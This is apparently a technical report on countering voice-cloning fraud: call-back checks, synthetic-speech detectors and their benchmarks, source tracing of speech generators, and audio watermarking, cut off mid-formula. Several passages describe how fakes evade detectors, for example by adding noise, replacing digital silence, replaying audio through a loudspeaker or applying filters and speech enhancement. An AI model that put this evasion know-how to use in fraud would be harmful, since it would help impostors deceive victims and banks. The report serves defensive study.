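Calling back on a saved number and asking for an agreed code word both work without judging how the voice sounds. The phone network connects a call-back to whoever holds the saved number. A fraudster can copy a daughter's voice and display her number on an incoming call without being able to answer her phone. Cloning software can learn from a recording how someone speaks, but the recording doesn't contain a code word agreed in private. Better clones therefore don't weaken either check. Both also work just as well against a human mimic, so the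 person being called never has to decide whether AI was involved.

Call-backs perhaps fail most often because the victim never makes one. Del Mastro's single call to her daughter ended the fraud immediately, but she made it five hours late. The kidnapping story made hanging up feel dangerous, and the secrecy of the supposed acquisition gave Molesini a reason not to ask around. Molesini had a known number for Messina and could see that the message came from a different one. If he had called the known number, the scheme would probably have collapsed on its first day.

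Calling back to check a caller's identity helps only if the number was known before the call or comes from an independent source, such as a bank card. A number supplied by the caller is worthless for this, and so is a reassuring call from a lawyer the caller recommended. Even a saved contact can fail if thieves have taken over the real person's phone number or messaging account. If the real person doesn't answer, that proves nothing, though it may frighten a parent further.

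A code word works only if the family has chosen it beforehand and can remember it under stress, and a child who really is in trouble may forget it. A fraudster could also learn the word by phoning one relative in a cloned voice and asking for it, then use it on another.

Neither check helps when the right person sincerely passes on a false instruction. If Tramarin had called Molesini back on a number he had known for years, the real Molesini would have confirmed the transfers. To catch this kind of fraud, someone has to question the payment itself, as Banco BPI did.

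Calling back the number on the bank card can confirm whom an AI assistant is acting for. A code word is harder to arrange because the assistant would have to say it to prove its identity. An impostor who convinced the assistant that they were the customer could learn the word and use it to deceive the real customer.

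## Detecting synthetic speech by machine

A call-back checks one suspicious call at a time. Banks, contact centres and online platforms handle too many recordings to check this way, so some buy detectors that analyse the sound. A detector addresses only the first of the five questions, whether the speech is synthetic. Identifying the generator requires separate methods.

### From sound to score

Detectors have two parts. A feature extractor turns the sound into numbers that describe it, and a classifier trained on labelled examples of real and synthetic speech turns those numbers into a single score. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* finds this design in every current system. The systems differ mainly in where their features come from.

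Some detectors use features that engineers designed by hand, often from a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. The engineers meant these features to describe real speech, not the characteristics of a particular generator's output, which is probably why the features are still useful. Other detectors, such as AASIST, learn their own features from the raw waveform, the sequence of sound-pressure readings that makes up a digital recording.

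Most of the strongest recent systems use features from a large pretrained speech model such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM. These models learn from huge amounts of unlabelled real speech, broadly by inferring hidden stretches of a recording from the rest. To build a detector, a developer runs clips through the model and trains a small classifier on the values it computes internally. The developer can also train the pretrained model further on examples of fakes, which may raise accuracy on familiar generators and lower it on new ones. Many teams combine the scores of several detectors.

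The best detectors respond mainly to faint traces in the waveform, whereas a human listener would notice odd intonation. Some of those traces are accidents of how researchers assembled their data. In the ASVspoof collections of 2019 and 2021, the real recordings tended to have longer silences at the beginning and end than the fakes, so a program could do well by timing the silence. Other programs relied on stretches of perfect digital silence, which a microphone in a real room does not record. Researchers fooled one such detector by adding noise and replacing the digital silence with a recording of a quiet room, neither of which takes much skill.

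### The ASVspoof challenges

Much of what researchers know about detectors comes from ASVspoof, a series of challenges named after automatic speaker verification, the technology that recognises customers by voice. The series grew out of a 2013 conference session. The first challenge, in 2015, covered text-to-speech and voice conversion, and the 2017 round covered replay, in which an attacker plays back a recording. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) describes a third round that included all three kinds of attack, introduced neural generators and attracted 63 teams. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) reports that the audio had until then been fairly free of noise and compression. The fourth round added the effects of compression and transmission. ASVspoof 5 then replaced recordings of about 100 people with audiobook readings by almost 2,000. It also included adversarial attacks, which are fakes processed to defeat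 a detector or a speaker verification system.

### Two errors and their price

A detector can reject real speech or accept a fake. A stricter threshold stops more fakes but also rejects more real speech. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where both errors are equally common. It is convenient for comparing systems, but finding that threshold requires knowing which recordings are real, and the two errors are rarely equally serious.

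ASVspoof 5 therefore ranked teams by a detection cost function:

DCF = β × (rate of rejecting real speech) + (rate of accepting fakes)

The weight β is the penalty for rejecting a real clip divided by the penalty for accepting a fake, multiplied by the ratio of real clips to fakes. In their 2024 overview of the challenge, Wang and colleagues set those penalties at 1 and 10 and assumed that 5% of clips would be fake, so β = (1/10) × (0.95/0.05) = 1.90. The error rate on real clips therefore counts for nearly twice as much as the error rate on fakes, because having 19 real clips for every fake outweighs the tenfold higher penalty for accepting a fake.

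A system that accepts everything never rejects real speech but accepts every fake, so its DCF is exactly 1. A useful detector needs a lower DCF. Team T36's detector had an EER of 3.41%, which gives a DCF of 2.90 × 0.0341, or about 0.099, at the equal-error threshold. At the best possible threshold, its DCF was 0.094.

### Choosing the threshold in advance

That last figure is the minimum DCF, which the organisers calculate by finding the best threshold after the fact. A bank has to choose its threshold before the calls come in. The actual DCF measures performance with a threshold chosen in advance, and it can be very poor even for a detector that separates real speech from fakes well.

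For a threshold to work on new data, the scores need a fixed meaning. The usual choice is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times likelier the sound would be if the speech were real than if it were fake. Scores that can be read this way are called calibrated. The policy that minimises the expected loss is then to accept a clip when its score is above −log β, about −0.64 here, which means accepting it unless the sound would be more than 1.9 times likelier if the speech were fake.

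Team T45 had the best detector in the challenge, with an EER of 2.59% and a minimum DCF of 0.075. But its actual DCF was 1.0, because its scores ran from 0 to 1, all above the decision threshold of −0.64, so it accepted every fake. The detector ranked the clips very well, but its scores were on the wrong scale. Wang and colleagues show that converting each score y to log(y/(1−y)) fixes most of the problem. Team T27 calibrated its scores before submitting them. Its minimum DCF was slightly worse, at 0.094, but its actual DCF was 0.138.

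Commercial detectors come with a preset threshold too. Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, tests them at that setting on clips whose labels it keeps private. In the June 2026 release of its *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, Reality Defender flagged 53.7% of real clips as fake and missed 3.6% of the fakes. Hive flagged 2.4% of the real clips and missed 30.5% of the fakes. Both products might do better at another threshold, but two error rates at one setting are not enough to tell. A third, open-source detector labelled every clip fake and so scored 50%.

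### Results of ASVspoof 5

Fifty-three teams took part. The evaluation set for the detection task contained about 139,000 real clips and 542,000 fakes. The fakes were made with 16 attacks absent from the training data, seven of them adversarial. One technique, Malafide, is a filter that hides the traces a generator leaves. Some contributors of the other fakes could also test them against stand-in detectors and tune them to work better.

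In the closed condition, teams could train only on the challenge's own data, which included eight other attacks. The best EER was 8.61%. The baseline detectors, AASIST and RawNet2, had done well on earlier ASVspoof data but had EERs of 29% and 36% here. In the open condition, teams could use outside data and pretrained speech models, and T45 had the best EER, 2.59%. Adversarial attacks were harder to detect than ordinary ones in both conditions, but the gap was much smaller in the open one.

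In the closed condition, the hardest attack to detect was MaryTTS, a legacy system that joins snippets of recorded speech. The easiest were two modern systems that can clone a voice from a short sample. This may be because much of MaryTTS's output is real human speech, with evidence of forgery only at the joins. In the open condition, MaryTTS was among the easiest attacks to detect, and the hardest was YourTTS, a freely available cloning model. Generators therefore can't be ranked by how detectable they are without specifying the detector, and a fraudster with old software may do better than one with new software.

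Compression strongly affected detection. The organisers passed some clips, real and fake, through ordinary codecs such as MP3, and others through Encodec, a neural codec. Neural codecs are learned compressors that rebuild speech from a compact code and discard what a listener would not miss, and they can also damage watermarks. Systems did worst on clips passed through Encodec, alone or combined with MP3, and next worst on clips passed through codecs that keep only the narrow frequency range of an old phone line. In the closed condition, the best system had a minimum DCF of 0.35 on Encodec clips and the runner-up had 0.55. In the open condition, the median for the better half of the teams was 0.26 on Encodec clips and below 0.2 on everything else.

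### Detectors on unfamiliar data

After the challenge, Wang's group invited the five best teams in the open condition to run the same detectors on other collections, and four accepted. Each subset had 3,000 real and 3,000 fake clips.

| Test data | EER of the four systems |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% to 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% to 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019, synthetic and converted speech | 16.3% to 26.6% |
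| ASVspoof 2021, phone and internet transmission | 13.1% to 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed media | 10.6% to 14.9% |
| In-the-wild clips of celebrities and politicians | 6.9% to 14.7% |

Outside ASVspoof 5, the only error rate below 10% was T43's 6.85% on the in-the-wild clips, which came from social networks and video sites. But T43 had the highest error rates on the main 2019 set and the 2021 transmission set, so it did not generalise either.

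Error rates tripled on the 2015 data for systems that had just coped with modern cloning, even though the 2015 fakes would be unlikely to fool many listeners now. Wang and colleagues conclude that detectors overfit to the acoustic or generative traits of particular datasets. The real speech may have contributed as much to the errors as the fakes did. In all the earlier ASVspoof sets, it came from one studio collection, which sounds quite different from volunteers reading audiobooks at home, and an EER does not show whether real or fake clips caused the errors.

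More training data helps up to a point. The organisers trained another detector, built on wav2vec 2.0, on every combination of the ASVspoof 2015, ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5 training sets, and tried each version on 14 test sets. The best combination, ASVspoof 2015 with ASVspoof 5, had an average EER of 11.0%, ranging from under 2% on one test set to almost 26% on another. Adding the 2019 data made the average slightly worse.

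*XMAD-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors across languages, speakers, generators and data sources, found an even sharper drop. Accuracy was usually as high as 100% on data similar to the training data, but sometimes close to chance on other data. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, by the speech scientist King, cites an experiment in which some detectors did poorly even on generators from their own training data after small changes to those generators, such as a different random seed (the arbitrary number that starts the generation process). King thinks developers can probably make detectors robust to changes that small. New kinds of generator are a harder problem because people keep inventing them.

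### Current commercial voices and phone calls

ASVspoof 5 used few of the products that people now hear on the phone. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on ten text-to-speech systems, including ElevenLabs, OpenAI, Cartesia, iFlytek and Qwen3-TTS. The evaluation set had more than 100,000 clips in English, Singapore English, Japanese, Vietnamese and two varieties of Mandarin. The organisers degraded the clips with random sequences of effects such as added music, echo, compression and the loss of high and low frequencies.

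The best team had an equal error rate (EER) of 5.10%. The team with the lowest EER on the English practice set, 1.27%, came second with 5.67%. An older wav2vec 2.0 and AASIST detector, trained on ASVspoof 2019 data, had an EER of 42.6%, barely better than guessing. Many of the clips from commercial services used stock voices, and the cloned voices came from open-source systems, so the results apply at least as well to a bank's legitimate voice assistant as to a fraudster using a commercial cloning service.

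Vendors report much better figures. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, describe the Podonos leaderboard of 29 October 2026, on which two models from their own company, Neural Defend, shared first place. Each made three errors on 4,524 clips, for an accuracy of 99.93%. Thirteen of the 28 systems reached 95%, up from four in June. Half the test clips are real, and nine of the eleven downloadable systems scored between 48% and 63%, so a free off-the-shelf detector may do little better than chance.

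The leaders' high scores come from an easy setting. The clips are in English, and all the real speech comes from three clean public collections that any vendor could have trained on. Knowing how those collections sound would help a detector recognise the real speech, which is half the test, and King warns that machine learning will exploit flaws in how a dataset was put together. Vendors also run their own software and send in the answers, and under the current rules they see their score before deciding whether to publish it. Podonos has released two versions of the clips that imitate phone lines, but no results on them had appeared by the end of October.

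Synthetic speech is harder to detect over the phone because the network cuts off high and low frequencies and compresses the rest, which can erase the traces a detector relies on. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, Microsoft researchers Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) built a test around this problem. Eighty people played honest customers and fraudsters in conversations with call-centre agents. The fraudsters chose their own text-to-speech tools, ten in all, and either fed the voice directly into the call or played it to the phone through a loudspeaker.

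When set to flag 1% of real speech, the researchers' preferred system caught 88.2% of the fakes fed directly into the call and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. These figures average its decisions after 2 to 15 seconds of speech. Detectors trained only on standard research datasets did far worse on these calls than on laboratory data. Sending training fakes through real phone calls helped more than using a bigger model. A detector with 3.55 million parameters, about a ninetieth the size of the others, caught 89.4% of the directly fed fakes after training on the full mixture of data.

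The loudspeaker gap affects more than one system. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) found, from 132.5 hours of re-recorded audio, that playing a fake aloud and recording it again made it significantly harder to detect, while detection of real speech put through the same process was unaffected. A fraudster who holds a phone up to a laptop simply because it is the easiest method therefore also makes the fake harder to detect.

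### When synthetic calls are rare

When few calls are synthetic, a detector with an error rate of a few per cent can flag mostly real ones. Suppose that one call in 1,000 is synthetic, so 100,000 calls include 100 synthetic ones. T36's detector had an EER of 3.37% on the ASVspoof 5 clips in the comparison above. With that error rate in both directions, it would catch about 97 of the 100 synthetic calls and also flag about 3,367 of the 99,900 real ones. About 2.8% of the flagged calls (97 of 3,464) would be synthetic.

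The table repeats the sum with other error rates.

| Source of the error rates | Real calls flagged | Synthetic calls caught | Synthetic share of flagged calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| T36 on ASVspoof 5 clips | 3,367 | 97 | 2.8% |
| T36 on in-the-wild clips (14.71%) | 14,695 | 85 | 0.6% |
| Delgado and colleagues, fed directly into the call | 999 | 88 | 8% |
| Delgado and colleagues, through a loudspeaker | 999 | 76 | 7% |
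| Neural Defend on the Podonos clips | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Even if the last detector somehow performed as well on real phone calls as it did on the leaderboard, about half the callers it flagged would be human. That share depends heavily on how common synthetic calls are. If one call in twenty were synthetic, as the ASVspoof 5 organisers assumed, about 60% of the calls that T36's detector flagged would be synthetic.

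If only 2.8% of flagged callers are fake, the detector's usefulness depends on what the bank does with them. If the bank hung up on all of them, it would break even only if a missed fake cost about 35 times as much as losing a real caller. At ten times as much, the bank would do better without a detector. A stricter threshold for flagging calls would help, since an equal-error threshold is the wrong choice when fakes are this rare. If the bank only asks flagged callers one more security question, a false alarm takes little time, and the detector might well be worth having.

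A detector score that means little on a random call to a helpline may mean a lot when someone checks a single call demanding ransom money, because such a demand is already suspicious.

### When honest callers are synthetic too

In the calculations so far, success has meant detecting a synthetic voice. But a bank wants to find fraud, and synthetic speech is evidence of fraud only if fraudsters use it more often than honest callers do. The strength of that evidence is the share of fraudulent calls that use synthetic speech divided by the share of honest calls that do.

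If half of all fraudulent calls use synthetic speech and one honest call in 1,000 does, a synthetic voice multiplies the odds of fraud by 500. If one honest call in five uses it, the odds rise by a factor of only 2.5. Once half of honest calls are synthetic too, even a perfect detector of synthetic speech would not help identify fraud. These shares are invented, but the share of honest calls that use synthetic speech is clearly rising, as products such as Grok Bot phone businesses for their subscribers. Some callers also have no other voice. King notes that synthetic voices help people with motor neurone disease, which can take away the ability to speak.

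Suppose a bank's helpline receives 100,000 calls, including 20,000 from customers' own AI assistants and 100 from fraudsters using synthetic voices. A perfect detector of synthetic speech would flag all 20,100, of which only 0.5% would be fraudulent. If the bank blocked every flagged call, it would mostly be blocking its customers.

Detection is still useful when a caller claims to be a particular person. If the caller claims to be someone's daughter, or a chief executive phoning about a secret acquisition, and the voice is synthetic, the claim is almost certainly false. A caller that introduces itself as an AI assistant has already disclosed what a detector could find out, which is that the voice is synthetic.

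### What counts as spoofed speech

ASVspoof 5 counts a clip as spoofed if it came from text-to-speech or voice conversion. Some participants questioned this definition, and Wang and colleagues accept that they have a point. Neural codecs rebuild a voice in much the same way as the last stage of many speech generators and leave similar traces, so a detector can misclassify real speech that has been through a codec as fake. Neural speech enhancement, which cleans up noisy recordings, might have the same effect. The organisers write that such traces may no longer be a reliable sign of spoofing, and that the definition needs to change along with the technology.

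Researchers label the same kind of recording in opposite ways. In the ASVspoof 5 evaluation, a human voice that has passed through Encodec, a neural codec, counts as real. Delgado and colleagues ran real speech through Encodec and similar programs and labelled the result fake, as an easy way to get more training data. When they later tested their detectors on ASVspoof 5, they left out the Encodec clips. Delgado is also an organiser of ASVspoof 5, so the difference is deliberate, and each label suits its purpose. King describes another detector whose training fakes were real recordings put through neural codecs. It performed well on fakes from an unfamiliar generator that uses such a codec. But it had learned to recognise the codec, so it could mistake real speech for fake on internet calls, which may legitimately use one.

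Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* that heavy compression with Encodec or DAC, another neural codec, mainly made detectors worse at recognising real speech. A third codec, X-Codec, did more harm to the detection of fakes. If a phone company or calling app adopted a codec like Encodec or DAC, its users would probably trigger false alarms repeatedly, because the compression would affect all their calls. The calculation for rare synthetic calls spreads false alarms evenly across all callers, so it would greatly underestimate the rate for these users.

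Other cases are difficult whichever codec is involved. Editing software can replace one word in a genuine recording. Voice anonymisation alters a speaker's voice to hide their identity, usually with the same techniques as voice conversion. A whistleblower might have good reason to use it. The ASVspoof 5 rule classes the whistleblower's anonymised speech as spoofed, along with the speech of a fraudster who uses live conversion to sound like a bank manager, although both people are speaking their own words.

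No single definition of synthetic speech will suit everyone. A bank that checks customers by voice needs to know whether the sound came from the customer's own throat, so it should reject the anonymised voice. A listener who wonders whether a machine is choosing the words should count both callers as human. Detectors check only for the kind of traces that speech generators leave in a clip.

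## Tracing synthetic speech to the system that generated it

Speech generators leave different traces in their audio, and source tracing uses these differences to work out, from the sound alone, which generator produced a synthetic clip. It usually starts after a detector or an investigator has concluded that the clip is synthetic.

Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen (2025), in *Advancing Zero-Shot Open-Set Speech Deepfake Source Tracing*, set out three versions of the task:

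1. In closed-set tracing, a program scores the clip against every generator on a fixed list and picks the highest score. It has to pick one, even if the true generator is missing from the list.
2. Open-set tracing allows the answer "none of these", which the program gives when even the best score falls below a threshold.
3. Source verification compares a clip with reference clips from a single generator and decides only whether they match. Nobody needs to know the generator's name.

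A laboratory that receives a ransom voicemail faces the open-set task, because the kidnapper could have used any software. Source verification might help police connect two voicemails before anyone knows which system generated them.

Closed-set tracing, where every system tested also supplied training clips, is close to solved on research data. In *Source Tracing of Synthetic Speech Systems Through Paralinguistic Pre-Trained Representations*, Girish, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) picked the right system 99.56% of the time among the 19 in ASVspoof 2019, and 99.04% among 12 in a Chinese collection.

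### How a program learns to compare generators

Many tracing systems use metric learning, which trains a neural network to place similar things close together. Koutsianos, Zacharopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Speech Source Tracing using Metric Learning*, adapted it from speaker recognition. One of their versions works as follows:

1. The program takes a two-second segment of a clip and measures its energy in 40 frequency bands over time.
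2. A neural network reduces those measurements to a vector, a list of between 10 and 512 numbers.
3. During training, the program processes several clips from each of several generators and averages each generator's vectors into a centroid. It then adjusts the network to pull each clip towards its own generator's centroid and push it away from the others.
4. To test a new clip, the program compares its vector with a stored one. If the two are similar enough, it concludes that the same generator made both clips.

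The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, cos(x, y) = x·y / (|x||y|). It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a clip x from generator j, the training step minimises

loss = −log( exp(S_j) / Σ_k exp(S_k) ), where S_k = w·cos(x, c_k) + b.

Here c_k is the centroid of generator k, and the network learns w and b along with its other parameters. The loss is small when x is much closer to its own generator's centroid than to any other. The program leaves x out when it calculates that centroid, so x's similarity to itself doesn't lower the loss.

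To add a new generator, a program that identifies generators by comparing speech with stored examples needs only some examples of the new generator's speech. In *STOPA*, Firc, Chhibber and colleagues (2025) compare this to antivirus companies adding signatures for new viruses, and argue that retraining a classifier for every new generator is impractical.

### Results on MLAAD and STOPA

Most of this research uses MLAAD, a collection of synthetic speech. *MLAAD* (2024) lists commercial systems such as OpenAI's TTS-1 HD and downloadable ones such as Qwen3-TTS. The fifth version covers 82 TTS models and 38 languages, and the ninth covers 140 models and 51 languages.

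Koutsianos's group trained on 24 of these systems and tested on 64. Just over half the test clips came from systems absent from the training data. The centroid method had an equal error rate (EER) of 4.94%. Training the network to pick the generator from a list by a clear margin did slightly better, at 4.63%. The network had only 1.4 million parameters, and a network more than 200 times larger did no better.

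STOPA, a harder test, contains about 700,000 clips from 13 systems. Its creators built the systems by combining eight acoustic models, which turn text or another person's speech into a spectrogram, with six vocoders, which turn the spectrogram into a waveform. A tracing program may train on only three of the systems. It then stores examples from five others and must identify clips from those five when they are mixed with clips from the remaining five, which it has never encountered. In the first experiments, equal error rates ranged from 35% to 50%, where 50% is equivalent to guessing.

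Chhibber's group improved on this by using a large pretrained speech model and training on six more generators from ASVspoof 2019. Plain cosine comparison had an equal error rate of 29.9% at telling the stored generators apart and 16.4% at rejecting generators with no stored examples. Training a small classifier on the stored clips cut the first figure to 13.1% but raised the second to 21.6%. Nine training generators may be too few, since speaker recognition networks typically learn from thousands of speakers.

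The table compares four verification experiments. "Reference clips" is the number of examples of a generator that the program could compare with a new clip.

| Experiment | Training generators | Reference clips | EER on MLAAD | EER on another collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koutsianos and colleagues | 24 | 1 | 4.6% | Not tested |
| Negroni and colleagues, *Source Verification* | 41 | 5 | 4.8% | 25.5% (ASVspoof 2019) |
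| Negroni, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* | 41 | 1 | 10.5% | 25.6% (ASVspoof 2019) |
| Firc, Lička and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Pairwise Verification in Synthetic Speech Source Tracing* | 24 | 1 | 8.6% | 30.8% (STOPA) |

Both of Negroni's experiments tested only generators absent from training, so the programs learned something that carries over to new systems. But error rates rose sharply on speech from a different collection. In a separate test in *Forensic Similarity*, the equal error rate also rose as clips got shorter, from 14.5% at four seconds to 24.9% at half a second.

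Systems may do well on MLAAD partly because of clues that have little to do with the generator. *Multilingual Source Tracing of Speech Deepfakes* (2025) points out that no TTS model in MLAAD covers every language and no language includes every model, so recognising the language narrows the choice. Voices cause the same problem. The 2026 paper by Firc's group cites an experiment in which a tracing score fell from about 0.99 to 0.74 when all the generators used the same voice.

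### Training on pairs

Source verification is the task of deciding whether two clips came from the same generator. *The Hidden Cost of Pairwise Verification* compared training a program directly on pairs of clips with an older approach, which trains a program to name generators from a list and then compares its vectors for the two clips. Training on pairs gave equal error rates (EERs) of 12% to 15% on MLAAD, against 8.6% for the older approach. On STOPA, every method had an EER of about 28% to 32%.

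Pairwise training moved the average scores of matching and non-matching pairs further apart, but it also spread the scores out, so more non-matching pairs scored as high as true matches. It also confused closely related models, mixing up two variants of Bark 1,269 times at a strict threshold, against 480 for the older approach. One reason may be that it concentrated 99% of the variation between vectors in about 13 directions, compared with 121 under the older approach. But the older approach still worked well when the researchers limited its vectors to 10 or 13 numbers, so the loss of dimensions cannot be the whole explanation.

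Results at strict thresholds matter most for forensic work, because a false match could point investigators at the wrong company. With the threshold set to allow one false match in 1,000, the older approach recognised about 19% of true matches on MLAAD and 1.2% on STOPA. A match therefore multiplies the odds that two clips share a generator by about 190 on MLAAD (19% divided by 0.1%) but only about 12 on STOPA.

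### Unknown generators and visible reasons

Letting a program answer "none of these" works well in some tests. In *Anchoring the Unknown*, Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026) trained a program to learn one reference vector for each of 120 generators from the ninth version of MLAAD. It named the right generator 98.23% of the time, and 99.76% after the researchers merged versions of the same model into 110 groups. At a threshold that caught 95% of the clips from ten unfamiliar systems, it wrongly rejected 2.04% of clips from known generators. The researchers split each known generator's clips randomly between training and testing, so the two sets probably shared voices.

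*Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro, 2026) describes a system that stores several prototypes for each generator, which are small regions of spectrograms from training clips. The system searches a new clip's spectrogram for the closest match to each prototype and combines the similarity scores to choose a generator. An examiner can therefore see which part of the clip resembled which training example. These matches are part of how the system reaches its answer, whereas most explanations of neural networks come from a separate analysis afterwards and may not reflect how the network reached its answer.

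The tracer, trained on English clips from the eighth version of MLAAD, identified the exact model 88% of the time and the model's family 99.65% of the time, slightly better than the same network without prototypes. For 38 of the 44 families, the most-used prototype lay above 3,000 hertz. Recorded phone calls lose high frequencies, so they would probably lack much of this evidence.

To test the tracer on unfamiliar systems, the researchers used the 11 families most recently added to MLAAD, a realistic choice because a laboratory is most likely to lack examples of the newest generators. On average, the tracer rejected 69% of their clips as unknown. It rejected 94% of those from MiniCPM-o but only 2.4% of those from Veena, and it attributed 99.7% of Veena's clips to a version of another model, Orpheus. The mistake is understandable because both systems are built on the same kind of language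 model, but it would still have led an investigator to the wrong product.

Accuracy fell from 99% on English to an average of 61% across 38 other languages. Much of that drop came from four families whose English training clips all used one voice. Without them, accuracy in the other languages was 89%.

### Generators designed to be traceable

A provider could make tracing easier by changing the generator. Watermarking adds a signal for this purpose. In *Traceable TTS*, Zhao, Niu and colleagues (2025) instead trained F5-TTS, a freely available text-to-speech model, so that its ordinary output is easier to recognise. They paired it with a detector meant to recognise only that model.

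Zhao's team trained F5-TTS to produce speech that a detector could identify more easily, while keeping its usual objective so that the speech still sounded good. This reverses the approach of generative adversarial networks, which train a generator to fool a detector. In each of ten rounds, the team adjusted the generator, produced new speech with it and retrained the detector. The detector had to separate the new speech from both real recordings and the output of the original F5-TTS, so it had to rely on traits that the training had introduced.

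Telling F5-TTS from real speech was easy with or without this training. A harder test added clips from three other TTS systems that the detector had not encountered. The detector's EER on this test was 11.5%, compared with 19.0% for one trained separately on the original F5-TTS. Automatic measures of speech quality improved slightly. MP3 compression raised the EER by less than two percentage points, and downsampling the audio to the rate of an old phone line raised it by four. Added noise raised it by 13 points and a change of pitch by 11.

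An error rate of 11.5% is still too high to accuse anyone on the strength of one clip. The detector also gives only a yes or no for one model, so it cannot identify which customer used that model. Zhao's group says the method survives a change of vocoder but reports no test of this. The training needs an unbroken mathematical path from the finished sound back to the text, which rules out many popular models that build speech from discrete codes. The method also depends on the provider's cooperation and does nothing about copies of the original model that people have already downloaded.

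### Four hard cases

**A new version of a known generator.** In *Understanding the strengths and weaknesses of SSL models*, Pîrlogeanu, Stan and Cucu (2026) trained four TTS designs on one woman's recordings and saved nine versions of each during training. Adding the official release of each design gave them 40 models. Their tracer gives a new clip the most common label among the 56 most similar stored clips. Its F1 score was about 0.98 for naming the design but only about 0.5 for naming the exact version. A score of 1 means that a tracer finds all of a model's clips and makes no false attributions.

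When the tracer had stored clips only from the official releases, it still recognised the design of the other versions, scoring 0.86 or 0.92 depending on which pretrained speech model supplied its features. A generator's design may therefore still be recognisable after a routine update. But if a company replaces the whole design behind a product and keeps the name, old examples might not help.

*The Hidden Cost of Pairwise Verification* reports that a program trained specifically to distinguish the large and small versions of a model called Parler did no better than guessing, but had a 2% error rate when distinguishing two Bark models trained on different data. Training data apparently leaves a more detectable trace in synthetic speech than model size does.

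**A fine-tuned open model.** Anyone can download an open model and train it further on a chosen voice. Pîrlogeanu's group did this with 500 recordings of a second woman. When the tracer had only the original model's clips to compare against, its score for identifying the design fell to 0.36 or 0.66, where guessing would give about 0.25. Adding clips from the fine-tuned models raised the score to 0.99. A laboratory won't have examples from a fraudster's private model before the first fraud, but recordings from that fraud could help it recognise the model in the next one. Cloning from a few seconds of speech usually leaves the model unchanged, so it may interfere less with tracing, but this experiment did not test it.

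In *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems*, Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the acoustic model of F5-TTS, and existing detectors also became less accurate, even though the fine-tuning had not targeted them. After one detector was trained on the fine-tuned model's output, its equal error rate (EER) on a separate collection fell from 19.42% to 7.46%.

Two services that use the same vocoder might look identical to a tracer, because the vocoder produces the final waveform. But when Pîrlogeanu's group gave the same vocoder to all the designs that use a separate one, the score for naming the design fell only slightly, to 0.94, so the rest of each system evidently leaves its own trace. Changing the vocoder after storing the examples cut the score much further, to between 0.55 and 0.63. Switching vocoders may therefore make a service harder to trace than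 sharing one with another service does.

Synthetic speech may pass through a second generator, for example when a fraudster runs it through voice conversion or a calling app cleans it up with neural speech enhancement. The clip then has two sources, and a tracer that can output only one source cannot identify both. Shin and colleagues found that a vocoder can leave detectable traces even when it only rebuilds a real recording, so the last program in the chain is likely to leave its own traces.

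That program can also damage the earlier traces. When Negroni and colleagues put clips through a speech enhancement program, the EER of source verification on MLAAD rose from 4.8% to 37.6%. Added noise raised it to 19% and MP3 compression to 15%. In *Perceptible or Not?*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that ten generators left consistent traces when they produced the same sentences repeatedly, but that alterations most listeners could not hear sharply reduced tracing accuracy. Audible changes to the emotion of the speech usually had little effect.

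### From the generator to the caller

Even a perfect tracer would identify only the system that generated the speech. If it traced the voice on the "bank's AI assistant" call to OpenAI's TTS-1 HD, the agent and the principal would still be unknown, because any developer with an account can use that model to speak any text.

Identifying the generator could still provide evidence against a caller. If a bank uses only one generator and the tracer finds another, the call is not from the bank, unless the bank has switched to a backup supplier. A match is weaker evidence. If every genuine call uses that generator and a fifth of the fraudulent ones do too, a match multiplies the odds that the call is genuine by only five. Fraudsters who learn which generator the bank uses can choose the same one, and a match then provides no evidence that the call is genuine.

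*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* describes a separate task called source speaker tracing, which involves determining whether two voice-converted clips began as speech from the same person. This might link several frauds to one human impostor. It doesn't apply to a voice agent that uses TTS, because the agent's speech has no human source speaker.

For an agent, the most useful result of tracing is often the name of a company that can look up which account produced the clip. If the generator is a downloadable model such as Qwen3-TTS, the fraudster may have run it on their own computer, in which case no provider would have a record of it.

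## Audio watermarks and how well they survive

A provider can make its audio easier to trace by adding a watermark, an inaudible signal that a matching detector can later find. Engineers design the watermark and detector together, so the signal is known in advance, whereas source tracing relies on whatever traces a generator happens to leave. Watermarking covers only audio that a cooperating company has marked, and it fails if the signal does not survive until the audio reaches the listener.

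### How an embedder and a detector learn together

AudioSeal, which anyone can download, is a well-documented example. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, built it from two neural networks. The embedder takes a recording and produces a faint extra sound of the same length. The detector takes any recording and estimates the probability that the mark is present at each of the 16,000 samples in a second of sound. One training step works as follows:

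1. The embedder takes a second of speech, s, and produces a watermark, δ. Adding them gives the marked clip, s + δ.
2. The program picks a few short stretches of the marked clip. It restores the original sound in some, replaces others with silence or a different recording, and leaves the rest alone. The detector therefore has to learn where the mark is, as well as whether there is one.
3. The program distorts the clip, for example with noise, echo, a filter or a change of speed. It chooses most often the distortions that the detector handles worst.
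4. The detector scores the marked and unmarked versions. The program then adjusts both networks to make detection more accurate and the mark harder to hear.

To keep the mark inaudible, the training uses auditory masking: people do not notice a quiet sound when a louder one occupies the same frequencies at the same moment. For each frequency band and short window of time, the program calculates

loudness(δ) − loudness(s)

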